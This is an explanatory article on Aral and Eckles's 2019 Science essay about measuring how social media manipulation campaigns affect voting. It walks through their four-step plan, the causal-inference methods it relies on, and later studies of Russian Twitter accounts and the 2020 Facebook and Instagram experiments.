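# Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles on measuring and countering social media manipulation of elections

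## What did Aral and Eckles argue in 2019, and why?

Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles, two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published "Protecting elections from social media manipulation" in the August 30, 2019 issue of *Science*. The essay was a Policy Forum, the journal's format for short pieces on science and public policy. It is about manipulation campaigns, which are organised efforts to sway voters with deceptive content, or with true content spread by foreign actors whom the law bars from taking part in the election. Aral and Eckles argued that researchers can measure how social media affects voting, but that nobody had measured how manipulation campaigns affect it, because researchers lacked the data and the platforms' cooperation. Aral called the answer "knowable but it is not known" in the Los Angeles Times' *How will Russian manipulation affect the 2020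 election?*

Aral and Eckles had both studied how online messages change behaviour. Aral leads the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and, according to Democracy Works' *A path forward for social media and democracy* (2024), has spent two decades studying how social media affects people's lives, including their politics and choice of partner. Eckles, who teaches marketing, had helped to run a Facebook experiment during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that the experiment's online get-out-the-vote message significantly increased voting.

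That experiment is a good reason to take the word "measurable" seriously. It repeated a 2010 trial that had also found an effect, this time in a presidential year, when such messages usually achieve less because voters already hear many other appeals to vote. But the experimenters chose at random who would see the message, whereas people running a manipulation campaign choose their audience deliberately and don't set aside a comparison group. Much of the essay is about how to measure effects without one.

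### The dispute over 2016

Eight months earlier, on December 17, 2018, two teams had released the first comprehensive outside analyses of Russia's social media campaign in the United States. They examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation in St. Petersburg that posed as Americans online. Both teams worked partly from data that the platforms had given the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee stressed in *New Reports Shed Light on Internet Research Agency’s Social Media Tactics* (2018) that the findings were the authors' and not necessarily its own.

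In *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues (2018) examined how the agency targeted particular groups of voters and which parts of its strategy gained the most traction. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues published the best-known figures in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*. They reported that the agency had reached 126 million people on Facebook, at least 20 million on Instagram and 1.4 million on Twitter. It had published about 61,500 Facebook posts across 81 pages, and users had engaged with its material about 77 million times on Facebook and 187 million times on Instagram.

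These large numbers all measure reach. None is an estimate of votes, and DiResta and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They complained that the platforms had left out users' comments and any record of how people came to follow the accounts, either of which would have helped to gauge impact. The data also ran through 2017, when the agency shifted much of its activity to Instagram, so an unknown share of those 187 million engagements came after Americans had voted. The team thought that click farms, businesses that sell artificial engagement, might have inflated the Instagram figures too.

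So experts knew roughly how far the campaign had spread but had to guess at its effects. According to MIT Sloan's *New MIT paper published in "Science" outlines plan to fight election interference* (2019), some scientists thought that Russian misinformation probably had not decided the 2016 election, because its reach was small, concentrated and selective. Others thought that trolls and hacking together had likely tipped the election to Donald Trump. There were similar arguments about the British referendum on leaving the European Union and about elections in Brazil, Sweden and India.

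A literature review by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes two sides of the American debate. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russia had swung the 2016 presidential election, while conceding that nobody would ever know for sure how large the effect was. In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts instead emphasised the role of American media. They argued that fiercely partisan right-wing outlets had grown for years, and that Fox News then amplified them and made them respectable. The disagreement affects whether defending against foreign interference or fixing problems in American media should come first.

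Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "interference". The case that Russia tipped the result usually includes the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and some commentators think the leak of those emails had more effect than anything the trolls posted. News of the emails spread largely through newspapers and television, so even a perfect measurement of the effect of social media posts would not test much of Jamieson's case. If it showed that the trolls changed few votes, Russia could still have changed more through the leak.

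The reviewers found little to no solid evidence that Russian bots or trolls had meaningfully affected voting in 2016, though they added that firm evidence might still be found. Aral and Eckles agreed. But the reviewers thought that exposure and voting were so hard to measure that researchers "may never know" how effective such campaigns are, whereas Aral and Eckles held that the methods already existed and that the obstacles were mostly a lack of access and will.

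### Why counting exposures does not settle it

Aral told the Los Angeles Times it was ironic that researchers are much better at measuring whether advertising sells shoes than whether manipulation threatens democracy. The example is useful because measuring the effect of shoe advertising poses the same difficulty without the politics.

Suppose a shop shows an advertisement for running shoes to people who have just searched for running shoes. Five percent of them buy a pair, compared with one percent of everyone else. An exposure is the serving of a message to a person. The shop can count its exposures exactly, but it still doesn't know what effect the advertisement had, because people who search for running shoes buy more of them anyway. Confounding is the false appearance of cause that arises when something else, here the wish for new shoes, drives both the exposure and the outcome. The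 shop wants to know the counterfactual, which is what those same people would have bought if they had never seen the advertisement.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so the standard method is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. Suppose the shop takes 20,000 people who have searched for running shoes, splits them at random into two equal groups, and shows the advertisement to one of them. Any difference between the groups in how much they want shoes is now due to chance. If 500 people in the group that saw the advertisement buy a pair, and 480 in the other group do, the estimated effect is 20 extra sales per 10,000 people, or 0.2 percentage points, far less than the four points that the raw comparison suggested.

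Even this estimate is uncertain, because luck alone could easily produce a difference of 20 sales. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The shop's 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in the sales rate to a rise of about 0.8, so after an experiment on 20,000 people, it still cannot tell whether the advertisement helped, hurt or did nothing.

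A difference of half a percentage point might not matter to a shop, but less than that can decide an election. Trump won Michigan by 0.27% of the vote, Pennsylvania by 0.72% and Wisconsin by 0.77%, according to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). How much a change in turnout changes the margin depends on whose supporters stay at home. Still, an effect large enough to matter politically can be small enough for a fairly large study to miss. Failing to detect an effect therefore does not show that it is too small to matter. A close result also does not show that any particular influence was decisive, because in a close election almost everything could have been.

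Confounding is severe in the Russian case. The Social Science Research Council cites an analysis by Adam Badawy, Emilio Ferrara and Kristina Lerman, who found that conservative Twitter users were about 31 times more likely than liberal ones to retweet Russian trolls. One would therefore expect people who saw the trolls' posts to vote heavily for Trump even if the posts changed nobody's mind.

### What the essay proposed, and what it left open

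Aral and Eckles proposed four steps: catalogue people's exposure to manipulation, combine those records with voting data, estimate how much the messages changed behaviour, and add up the changes to find the effect on the election's outcome.

"Voting" here covers both turnout, which is whether a person votes, and vote choice, which is whom they vote for. In the United States, each person's turnout is a matter of public record, but vote choice is secret, so researchers know it only from surveys or from the totals for an area. Aral pointed out in the Los Angeles Times that a campaign could in principle change a result through turnout alone. The Internet Research Agency seems to have had something like this in mind. DiResta and colleagues found posts that gave false instructions for voting by text message, promoted third-party candidates, or told people to stay at home because their vote did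 not matter.

Nobody had used the existing methods, which Aral blamed on a lack of commercial will, political will and, above all, data. Academics had routinely worked with Facebook and Twitter until the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. The platforms then pulled back. Aral and Eckles also warned that well-meant privacy rules could make matters worse by discouraging companies from keeping the records needed to audit an election.

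The essay does not claim that manipulation decided any election. InsideSources, a news site, reported, without quoting them, that neither author believed Russian interference had decided the 2016 result. This is reasonably consistent with Aral's comments in the Los Angeles Times, where he said that both sides of the debate relied on "armchair theories" and that there were no definitive answers. A person can be unconvinced that Russia swung the election without believing that anyone has disproved it.

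The essay's caution about effects is a little at odds with its confidence about danger. Aral and Eckles wrote that without an organised research agenda democracies "will remain vulnerable to foreign and domestic attacks", as Somers quotes them in *A 4-step plan for fighting social media manipulation in elections*. But the research was partly meant to find out how vulnerable democracies are. The claim is easier to defend if it means that a government that does not know which attacks work does not know which ones to spend money on stopping. Eckles made this point when he said "You cannot manage what you do not measure" in the MIT Sloan release.

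### How reporters and researchers used it

The press mostly took the essay as good news about what science could do. Quartz said it was possible to find out whether false news changed votes, and quoted Aral as saying that the analysis could run "not exactly in real time, but very quickly". According to an MIT News summary, Aral called the plan a "blueprint" in the Boston Globe and said it would work on past elections and, in near-real time, on the 2020 one. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Sinan Aral on the Threats of Social Media Manipulation on Elections* (2019) described the essay as presenting "new research on measuring manipulation". This is an overstatement, because the essay set out a research agenda and did not measure any campaign's effect on votes.

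The columnist who interviewed Aral for the Los Angeles Times called the practical obstacles "tremendous" and asked how anyone would get the platforms and the people who run elections to go along. Aral replied that six or seven years earlier he would have said such research was already happening. That is fair up to a point, but he was conceding that the plan depended on cooperation the companies had since withdrawn.

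InsideSources included the view of R. Kelly Garrett, a communication researcher at Ohio State University. His surveys had found that social media use had little effect on the accuracy of people's political beliefs during the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. Survey research after the 2016 election also suggested that the average American had seen only a handful of verifiably false stories. Garrett concluded that media effects tend to be small and depend on many other things, but that even small changes in belief can affect how people vote. His conclusion supports the doubters' view that the effect is probably small, but also Aral and Eckles's argument that it needs to be measured.

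Scholars have cited the essay for quite different purposes. Kim and colleagues cite it to argue that researchers cannot make an adequate causal claim without measuring exposure directly. They use this point to criticize earlier work on Russian Twitter accounts, including *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). They object that such studies presumed exposure from signs like which accounts a person followed. Following an account shows at most that a message could have appeared in someone's feed. Kim and colleagues instead had about 13,500 consenting Americans install a tool that recorded the advertisements each of them was served in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and then had outside firms match the participants to state voting records. This is close to the first two of the four steps, and the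 team did it without any data from Facebook.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, cite the essay only at the end, where they name manipulation as a topic that methods like theirs might help explain. But their study used the kind of test Aral and Eckles had described. Aral and Eckles had observed that platforms constantly test changes to their feeds, and that these tests expose people to different amounts of different content. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a reverse-chronological feed, and Huszár and colleagues compared what the two groups saw. They measured which politicians' tweets reached people and did not look at votes. They also cautioned that the comparison was not clean, because users with the old feed still saw posts that users with the new one had chosen to share.

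Rahimian and Colaresi (2025) cite the essay as background in *Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks*, as a sign of the attention that election security has received. They then model mathematically a different problem, the point at which harassment drives so many election officials to quit that the system collapses. A search found no formal published rebuttal of the essay.

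## How would the four steps measure a campaign's effect on an election?

Each of Aral and Eckles's four steps uses the results of the one before, so a mistake in the first can spoil the last.

### Step 1: Catalogue what people saw

Researchers would begin by collecting a campaign's texts, images and videos. According to Somers, they would record for each item whether someone paid to promote it, which platforms it appeared on, and when and how users reshared it. Resharing matters because users can keep spreading a paid advertisement for free, and a list of paid exposures would leave out everyone who saw it that way.

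The main danger is an incomplete catalogue. If nobody has identified a troll account, the people who saw its posts look unexposed, and researchers unknowingly compare exposed people with other exposed people. The campaign will then probably seem weaker than it was.

Software can help sort posts to a limited extent. In *Social News and Civic Engagement*, a study of Facebook during the 2012 US election, Solomon Messing trained a program on about 103,000 article summaries to tell public affairs from sport and entertainment. It found 84% of the public affairs items, and 93% of the items it labelled as public affairs were labelled correctly. But Messing warned that the program suited professional news writing, not informal posts, which are much harder to classify. Troll posts are mostly informal, and trolls write them to look like posts by ordinary Americans.

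Researchers must also decide how much each exposure counts, because many people never scroll far enough to see a post served in, say, twelfth place. Messing found that users clicked on public affairs stories in the top slot of their feed almost twice as often as on those that got no higher than fourth, and so counted only stories that reached the top three.

### Step 2: Link exposure to voting

To measure turnout, American researchers can use the voter file, the public record of who is registered and which elections they voted in. They need to match each person's platform account to that person's entry in the file, a process called record linkage.

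A Facebook experiment had shown in 2010 that this could work on a large scale. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook randomly divided its adult American users on the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The team then matched 6.3 million users to voting records using a procedure, set out in *Yahtzee*, that keeps individuals anonymous by matching users in groups.

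Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The reminder without faces made no measurable difference. This is a reason to keep a detailed catalogue in step 1, because a researcher who filed both versions under "reminder to vote" would have mixed a message that worked with one that apparently didn't.

The team had matched only about a tenth of the users, which made the result much less precise. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, was 0.17 points. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so matching ten times as many users would have cut it by a factor of about 3.2, to roughly 0.05, and narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 0.06–0.72 points to about 0.28–0.50. An effect of 0.2 points would be clear with the larger sample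 but hard to distinguish from chance with the smaller one. Precision also depends mostly on the smaller of the two groups in a comparison, which limited the benefit of having 60 million people see the message.

Matching was still difficult two years later. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, they tried to match 69 million voter records from 13 states to Facebook accounts, requiring an exact match on first name, last name, state and full date of birth. They matched 15 million, or just over a fifth. Some of the other voters had no Facebook account, but a nickname or typing error could prevent a match for those who did. Aral and Eckles suggested that platforms could match more voters by comparing registered addresses with the location data they already collect from phones, though this would clearly reduce voters' privacy.

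More matching would not reveal vote choice, so researchers would have to rely on surveys or area totals. Few people answer surveys, and some of those who do misremember or lie. Area totals dilute the effect because they include voters who never saw the posts. If 5% of an area's voters saw the posts and 1% of those switched sides, the area's result would move by 0.05 points of vote share, much less than other factors might move it.

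### Step 3: Estimate how much the messages changed behaviour

Once the data are linked, simply comparing the turnout of people who saw the campaign with that of people who didn't could be misleading. Aral and Eckles warned that estimates made without careful causal methods are often wrong by more than 100%, and by as much as 300 to 700% for unpaid exposure. If a post really changed turnout by 0.2 percentage points, an overestimate of 700% would put the effect at 1.6 points. The effect of unpaid exposure is especially easy to misjudge because the exposure comes through friends, who tend to resemble one another. Someone whose friends share a lot of political posts was probably interested in politics already.

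Nobody could decently run a manipulation campaign on a random half of the electorate to find out. Aral and Eckles proposed instead to reuse the platforms' routine tests of new ways to rank posts, since these also change how much of a manipulation campaign people see. The calculation is a simple division:

effect per exposure = difference in voting between the test groups ÷ difference in exposure between them

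Suppose a campaign is telling people that voting is pointless, and a platform gives a new ranking to a million users chosen at random while another million keep the old one. Users with the old ranking see six of the campaign's posts on average, and 60.0% of them vote. Users with the new ranking see four, and 60.2% vote. Turnout is 0.2 percentage points higher with two fewer posts, so each exposure lowers turnout by 0.1 points.

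If the researchers can match all two million users to the voter file, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 points of turnout per exposure to a loss of about 0.17. If they can match only a tenth of the users, the interval runs from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.11, so they can't tell whether the campaign reduced turnout.

The division is valid only if the new ranking affected voting solely through the number of campaign posts people saw. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking had no other effect on voting. If the new ranking also showed people more local news, and local news raises turnout, the estimate of the campaign's effect would wrongly include the effect of the news.

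Aral and Eckles cite a method for this problem from Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017). *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* discusses "fat hand" tests, which change several things at once. A video site, for example, can hardly show people more funny videos without showing them fewer serious ones. But the site has probably run hundreds of tests, and each will have changed the mixture differently. A researcher can separate the effects of different kinds of video by analysing the tests together, if there are at least as many tests as kinds of video and the tests vary the amount of each kind independently. The researcher must also have measured everything that matters. Pooling tests will not remove the effect of local news if nobody recorded how much local news people saw.

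When a test is weak, meaning it hardly changes exposure, the division brings back the confounding that randomisation was supposed to remove. Even random groups differ a little by luck, and a group that happens to contain more political enthusiasts will both see more political posts and vote more. With a weak test, most of the difference in exposure between groups comes from this luck. Peysakhovich and Eckles showed that adding more weak tests does not help, even if there are infinitely many. Their remedy is to ignore the tests whose effect on exposure looks like noise. To decide how strict to be, they split each test group into two halves, which share the same test but have unrelated chance differences, and they check how well exposure in one half predicts the outcome in the other.

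They tried this on data from 798 groups in real Facebook tests, and it beat the standard method, which had cut the error of a naive estimate by more than 70%. They had to invent the outcomes so that they would know the right answer. The trial therefore shows only that Facebook's tests varied enough for the method to work on the company's ordinary business measures. It did not involve votes, and a platform's tests might barely change how much of a particular troll campaign people see.

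The 2012 turnout experiment is an example of this division. Jones and colleagues found that turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among people whom Facebook had assigned to see its election messages (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44), after allowing for whether they had voted in 2010. About a third of the matched users never logged in that day. Dividing by the share who did gave an effect of 0.35 points on those the messages could reach. The division assumes that the messages had no effect on people who never logged in. Even here that was slightly doubtful, because Facebook also sent notifications to some people's phones, and a person could read one and vote without logging in.

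Messing's study comes closest to what Aral and Eckles had in mind, and they cite the dissertation behind it, *Friends that matter*. From late August 2012, Facebook slightly boosted links to news sites in the feeds of 1.12 million randomly chosen users. Those who later answered a survey had seen 40% more public affairs content in their top three feed slots than a comparison group with the ordinary feed. Of the boosted group, 70.9% said they had voted, against 68.9% of the others. By the same logic as the division above, Messing estimated that doubling a person's exposure to public affairs content raised reported turnout by 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

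The two-point estimate is hard to accept as it stands. Only 1% of the people invited to the survey responded, and Messing relied on their own reports of whether they had voted. The estimate is also about five times the effect of the 2010 message, which directly asked people to vote. The boost also lifted sports and entertainment stories from news sites, but Messing assumed that only the public affairs content mattered. That may be roughly right, since football coverage seems unlikely to make people vote, but the random assignment doesn't prove it.

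### Step 4: Add up the votes

The last step is to predict how each group of voters would have behaved without the campaign and add up the differences in each place where votes are counted. This requires some idea of how large the effects might be, so Aral and Eckles turned to research on ordinary campaigning.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on vote choice in general elections is zero. Aral and Eckles cite an interval of –0.27 to 0.83 percentage points from this work. Effects in this range are small but could still matter in an election.

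Suppose that a million voters saw a manipulation campaign and that the candidate it favoured won by 10,000 votes. At the bottom of the interval, the campaign backfired and lost its candidate 2,700 voters, and at the top it won over 8,300. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the interval for the margin runs from –5,400 to 16,600 votes. (Persuading a supporter to turn out, or an opponent to stay at home, changes the margin by only one.) This interval includes zero, so the campaign may have had no effect. It also includes values above 10,000, so the other candidate might have won without the campaign. To rule that out, researchers would need an upper bound below 0.5 points, or 5,000 switched votes.

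In a July 2017 draft, Kalla and Broockman read the same evidence slightly differently. They pooled the earlier studies of contact within two months of a general election and found an average effect of 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800, with an interval of –0.29 to 0.55. An effect at the top of that range would shift the invented margin by 11,000 votes, barely enough to change the winner.

These averages also come from mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by real campaigns, and a covert campaign that lies about who is speaking might do better or worse. Effects vary by setting too. The draft's average was 3.2 points for ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion long before an election can work at first but that its effect then decays, so anyone adding up votes should not count a post people saw in June as if they had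 seen it in November.

Aral and Eckles also cite one of the exceptions, Rogers and Nickerson's *Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?* (2013). It covers a close 2008 US Senate race in which many voters wrongly believed that the incumbent supported abortion rights. Two groups that supported abortion rights corrected this mistake by post and phone. In their draft, Kalla and Broockman estimate the effect on vote choice at 3.9 points, with an interval of 1.16 to 6.64. But the groups had first used a survey to find persuadable people, and most voters don't answer such surveys. If only 50,000 of the million voters in the invented case were this persuadable, and the campaign had no effect on the rest, it would have shifted the margin by about 1,200 to 6,600 votes, and the candidate would have won anyway.

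All these estimates also describe how manipulation works on average, while people usually want to know whether it changed a particular result. Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, points out that nobody can observe whether an intervention changed who won a single district, because the election happens only once. Walsh (2019), in *Experiments in Social Media*, gives a real example. One vote decided each of two races for the Vermont House of Representatives on the day of Facebook's 2010 experiment. In each, a Democratic woman beat a Republican man. If Facebook's users there were disproportionately young women, and young women leaned towards those candidates, they might have won because of the experiment.

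Slough worries that academics might swing elections by accident, so she recommends planning for the worst case instead of relying on averages. If an experiment reaches 10% of a district's registered voters, she allows for all of those who could change their vote doing so. The experiment is then safe only if the predicted margin is more than 10 to 20 points, depending on how those people would otherwise have voted. This caution is sensible when deciding whether to run an experiment, but it would be of little use for auditing an election after a big manipulation campaign, because a million exposed voters could in principle have changed almost any result.

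Aral and Eckles answered that a range of counterfactual vote totals is informative even if nobody can know the true one. This seems right, because the number of votes a campaign changed in a district is the average effect on the voters there multiplied by the number of voters, so a good estimate of that average limits what could have happened. Any plausible range would include wins for either candidate in Vermont, but almost certainly not in a district with a margin of 30 points. Slough's warning matters more when the average comes from somewhere else, as it does in the invented case, because voters in the district being studied may be unusually easy to sway.

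### People the campaign never reached

So far the arithmetic has covered only people who saw the messages. Aral and Eckles also called for research on spillover, the effect on people who did not see a message but were influenced by someone who did. In the Facebook experiments, spillover seems to have been larger than the direct effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the 2010 message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. For 2012, Jones and colleagues estimated 90,000 and 180,000.

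A simple comparison of the test groups would have missed most of these votes. In 2010, 98% of users saw the message with their friends' faces, so the people who saw nothing had nearly as many friends urging them to vote as everyone else did. The researchers had to look at how each person's turnout varied with the messages their friends received. Spillover also makes it harder to rule out that a campaign changed the result. Under Slough's worst-case approach, no margin in a contested race is large enough to rule that out if an effect could spread to every voter in the district.

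Aral and Eckles also wanted researchers to study effects on news coverage, which are even harder to measure with a ranking test. If a troll's false story gets onto the evening news, people in both test groups will hear it, and the difference between the groups will be the same whether the broadcast changed no votes or 50,000.

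## What have later studies found about exposure and voting?

Researchers have since carried out each of the four steps in some form, but no study below applies all four to a known manipulation campaign using measured exposure and random assignment.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Eady and colleagues came closest for the Russian campaign. They studied 1,496 Americans whom the polling firm YouGov had surveyed several times during 2016 and who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The team collected about 1.2 billion posts and retweets from the accounts these people followed, covering the eight months before the election. They then picked out the posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as the Internet Research Agency's.

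This gave them a list of potential exposures, meaning posts that could have appeared in a person's feed. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates typical exposure, because the median was zero. Just 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the potential exposures. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

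For steps 2 and 3, the team compared how respondents ranked Trump and Clinton in April with how they said they had voted in November. This removes the influence of anything fixed, such as being a lifelong Republican, but not of things that changed during the campaign. For example, someone who came to like Trump over the summer might then have started following accounts that retweeted trolls. The trolls would seem to have persuaded this person, who had already made up their mind.

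That kind of confounding should make the campaign look more effective than it was, but Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and voting, or between exposure and people's views on eight political issues. They estimated that exposure to the Russian posts was associated with a change of –0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from –1.15 to 0.78.

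They set this range beside Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The estimate counts people who switched between the candidates, so 0.78 points of switching would move the margin by 1.56. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and the effect was the same in every state, the top of the range would have moved each state's margin by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan but less than half his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Clinton needed more than Michigan to win. So if the estimate is read as causal, the Twitter posts alone are unlikely to have decided the election. Eady and colleagues stress that nobody can confidently read it that way, because exposure was not random.

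They also acknowledge other limits. They relied on Twitter's own list of Russian accounts, and Twitter has not explained publicly how it made the list. They analysed the text of posts but not images or videos. Their estimates depend mostly on the few heavily exposed people, and they warn that the result could have been different if the posts had reached other users. They studied only one platform and did not examine the theft of emails. Finally, they suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. That would have damaged trust in elections after people had voted, an effect that counting changed votes would miss.

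Kim and colleagues, who recorded the advertisements that appeared on people's screens, think targeted voter suppression advertising probably did lower turnout in the same election. Both results could be right, since a campaign can persuade some people to stay at home without changing anyone's preferred candidate.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study (the US 2020 study), a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms, used random assignment. One of its experiments tested the effect of leaving a platform. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election.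 The others received $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of staying off for the remaining five.

Leaving made no detectable difference to turnout, whether the team measured it with people's own reports or state voting records. The 95% intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, but not an effect as small as that of the 2010 Facebook reminder, which raised turnout by 0.39 points.

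The result for vote choice is harder to interpret. The team scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as –1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.046), which is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. (The team describes this as 1.3% of Trump voters, but the score is an average over everyone in the sample.) Taken alone, the result would be statistically significant. But the team tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The team had committed in advance to correcting for this, and the corrected value was 0.076, above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

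Two other results give reason to suspect that 0.026 is too high. Participants who left Facebook hardly changed their opinion of Trump, and Allcott and colleagues calculate that such a small change would normally go with a fall of only about 0.008 in the vote score. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

People who leave Facebook lose everything on it, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a manipulation campaign, which would be a tiny part of what they gave up. Participants who left knew less about recent news. They may also have believed fewer false stories, although that result was not statistically significant after the correction. If news and falsehoods push votes in opposite directions, the experiment measures only the net effect.

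### Removing political advertisements

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues described a narrower experiment in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). For the six weeks before the same election, Meta replaced the political advertisements in randomly chosen users' feeds with other advertisements. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. People in the Facebook comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, and the top 1% saw at least 175.

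Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or trust in the election. They may have had little chance to persuade anyone. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential advertisements asked for money, while only 26% tried to change minds.

The paper reports ruling out effects on turnout greater than "0.0069 percentage points", but this figure is evidently a proportion, so the bound is 0.69 percentage points. An experiment on this scale, designed to detect effects of about 1.5 points, could not rule out effects as small as seven voters in 100,000. The bound also depends on people's own reports of whether they voted. The estimate for Facebook from official voting records is less precise. After the same conversion, the estimated effect of seeing the advertisements ranges from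 a 3.2-point fall in turnout to a 1.3-point rise.

The results for vote choice leave room for an effect too. The team worked out how many votes a party gets for its money as follows:

- The average Democrat or Republican saw 55 more presidential advertisements for their own side than for the other. At $25.10 per thousand, these cost about $1.39.
- Seeing the advertisements was associated with 0.020 extra net votes per person for that person's own party, with a 95% interval from –0.002 to 0.042.
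- Dividing 0.020 by $1.39 gives 0.014 net votes per dollar, or about 14 per $1,000. The same division turns the interval into a range from about –1 to 30.

Net votes are changes in the margin between candidates. A Cato Institute brief on the experiment explains that they come from both new voters and people who switched candidates.

The interval includes zero, so the advertisements may have had no effect. But 30 net votes per $1,000 would be an excellent return. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of about six for television advertising, less than half their own central estimate.

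The advertisements cost so little that they could still be worth buying despite the null result. To match television, $1.39 of advertising would need to produce only about 0.008 net votes per person, or 0.8 percentage points, but the experiment's margin of error was about 2.2 points. The experiment would have needed roughly seven times as many participants to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing such an effect from zero.

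The calculation also depends on how the catalogue from step 1 defines a presidential advertisement. The figure of $1.39 per person uses a broad definition based on the advertisement's text. A narrower definition, based on financial ties to the campaigns, lowers the spending to $0.54 per person. That change alone raises the central estimate to 37 net votes per $1,000 and the top of the range to 77.

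These findings are also hard to apply to manipulation. Both parties advertised heavily, so if their advertisements worked equally well, removing all of them would leave the overall result much the same. The team therefore estimated the returns from each party's own supporters. A covert campaign for one candidate might have no opposing campaign to offset it. It might also start earlier, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that advertising may have more effect before the final six weeks, when fewer people have made up their minds.

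### What deceptive material reached people in 2020

Other papers from the US 2020 study are mainly step 1 work, and they measure exposure much better than anyone could in 2016. For *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues examined about a billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Unlike earlier studies of how posts spread, theirs had view counts as well as share counts. Among the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, Meta had labelled about 114,000 as false based on fact-checkers' ratings. The actual number of false posts is probably higher, because fact-checkers never looked at most posts.

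Ordinary users started 89% of the reshare chains for these false posts. González-Bailón and colleagues think this happened because Facebook penalised pages and groups for repeatedly posting falsehoods but did not penalise users in the same way. False posts also spread more slowly than others and relied more on long chains of friends. Aral and two colleagues had reported the opposite about speed on Twitter in 2018. Both findings could be correct because the platforms differ. A Facebook user can have at most 5,000 friends, whereas a Twitter account can have millions of followers.

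The number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90% between July and the start of December, and it was close to zero just before election day. Part of the fall coincided with emergency measures that Facebook took to slow the spread of harmful posts, although the team could not prove that the measures caused it. The two experiments ran from late September to early November, so participants who stayed on Facebook used it when unusually few false posts were spreading widely. The results may not apply to an election in which a platform does less to slow harmful posts.

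*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the paper closest to Aral and Eckles's first step. It covers 49 networks that Meta had caught hiding who was behind them. Together they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook and 3 million on Instagram, and three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Thirty-six of the networks seem to have used politics only to make money, so they were not manipulation campaigns in the sense of the 2019 essay. The other 13, which had strategic goals such as swaying public debate, reached 15.3 million people on Facebook.

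Appel and colleagues found that the three largest networks owed much of their reach to unconnected users who reshared their posts. The networks paid to promote only 0.6% of their posts. The material reached many people, but among participants who saw any of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of only 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. The paper does not measure whether the material affected voting.

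One experiment in the project, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), did reduce consenting users' exposure, by about 70% over several months, to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. These sources included pages, groups, websites and Instagram accounts. The reduction had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such material.

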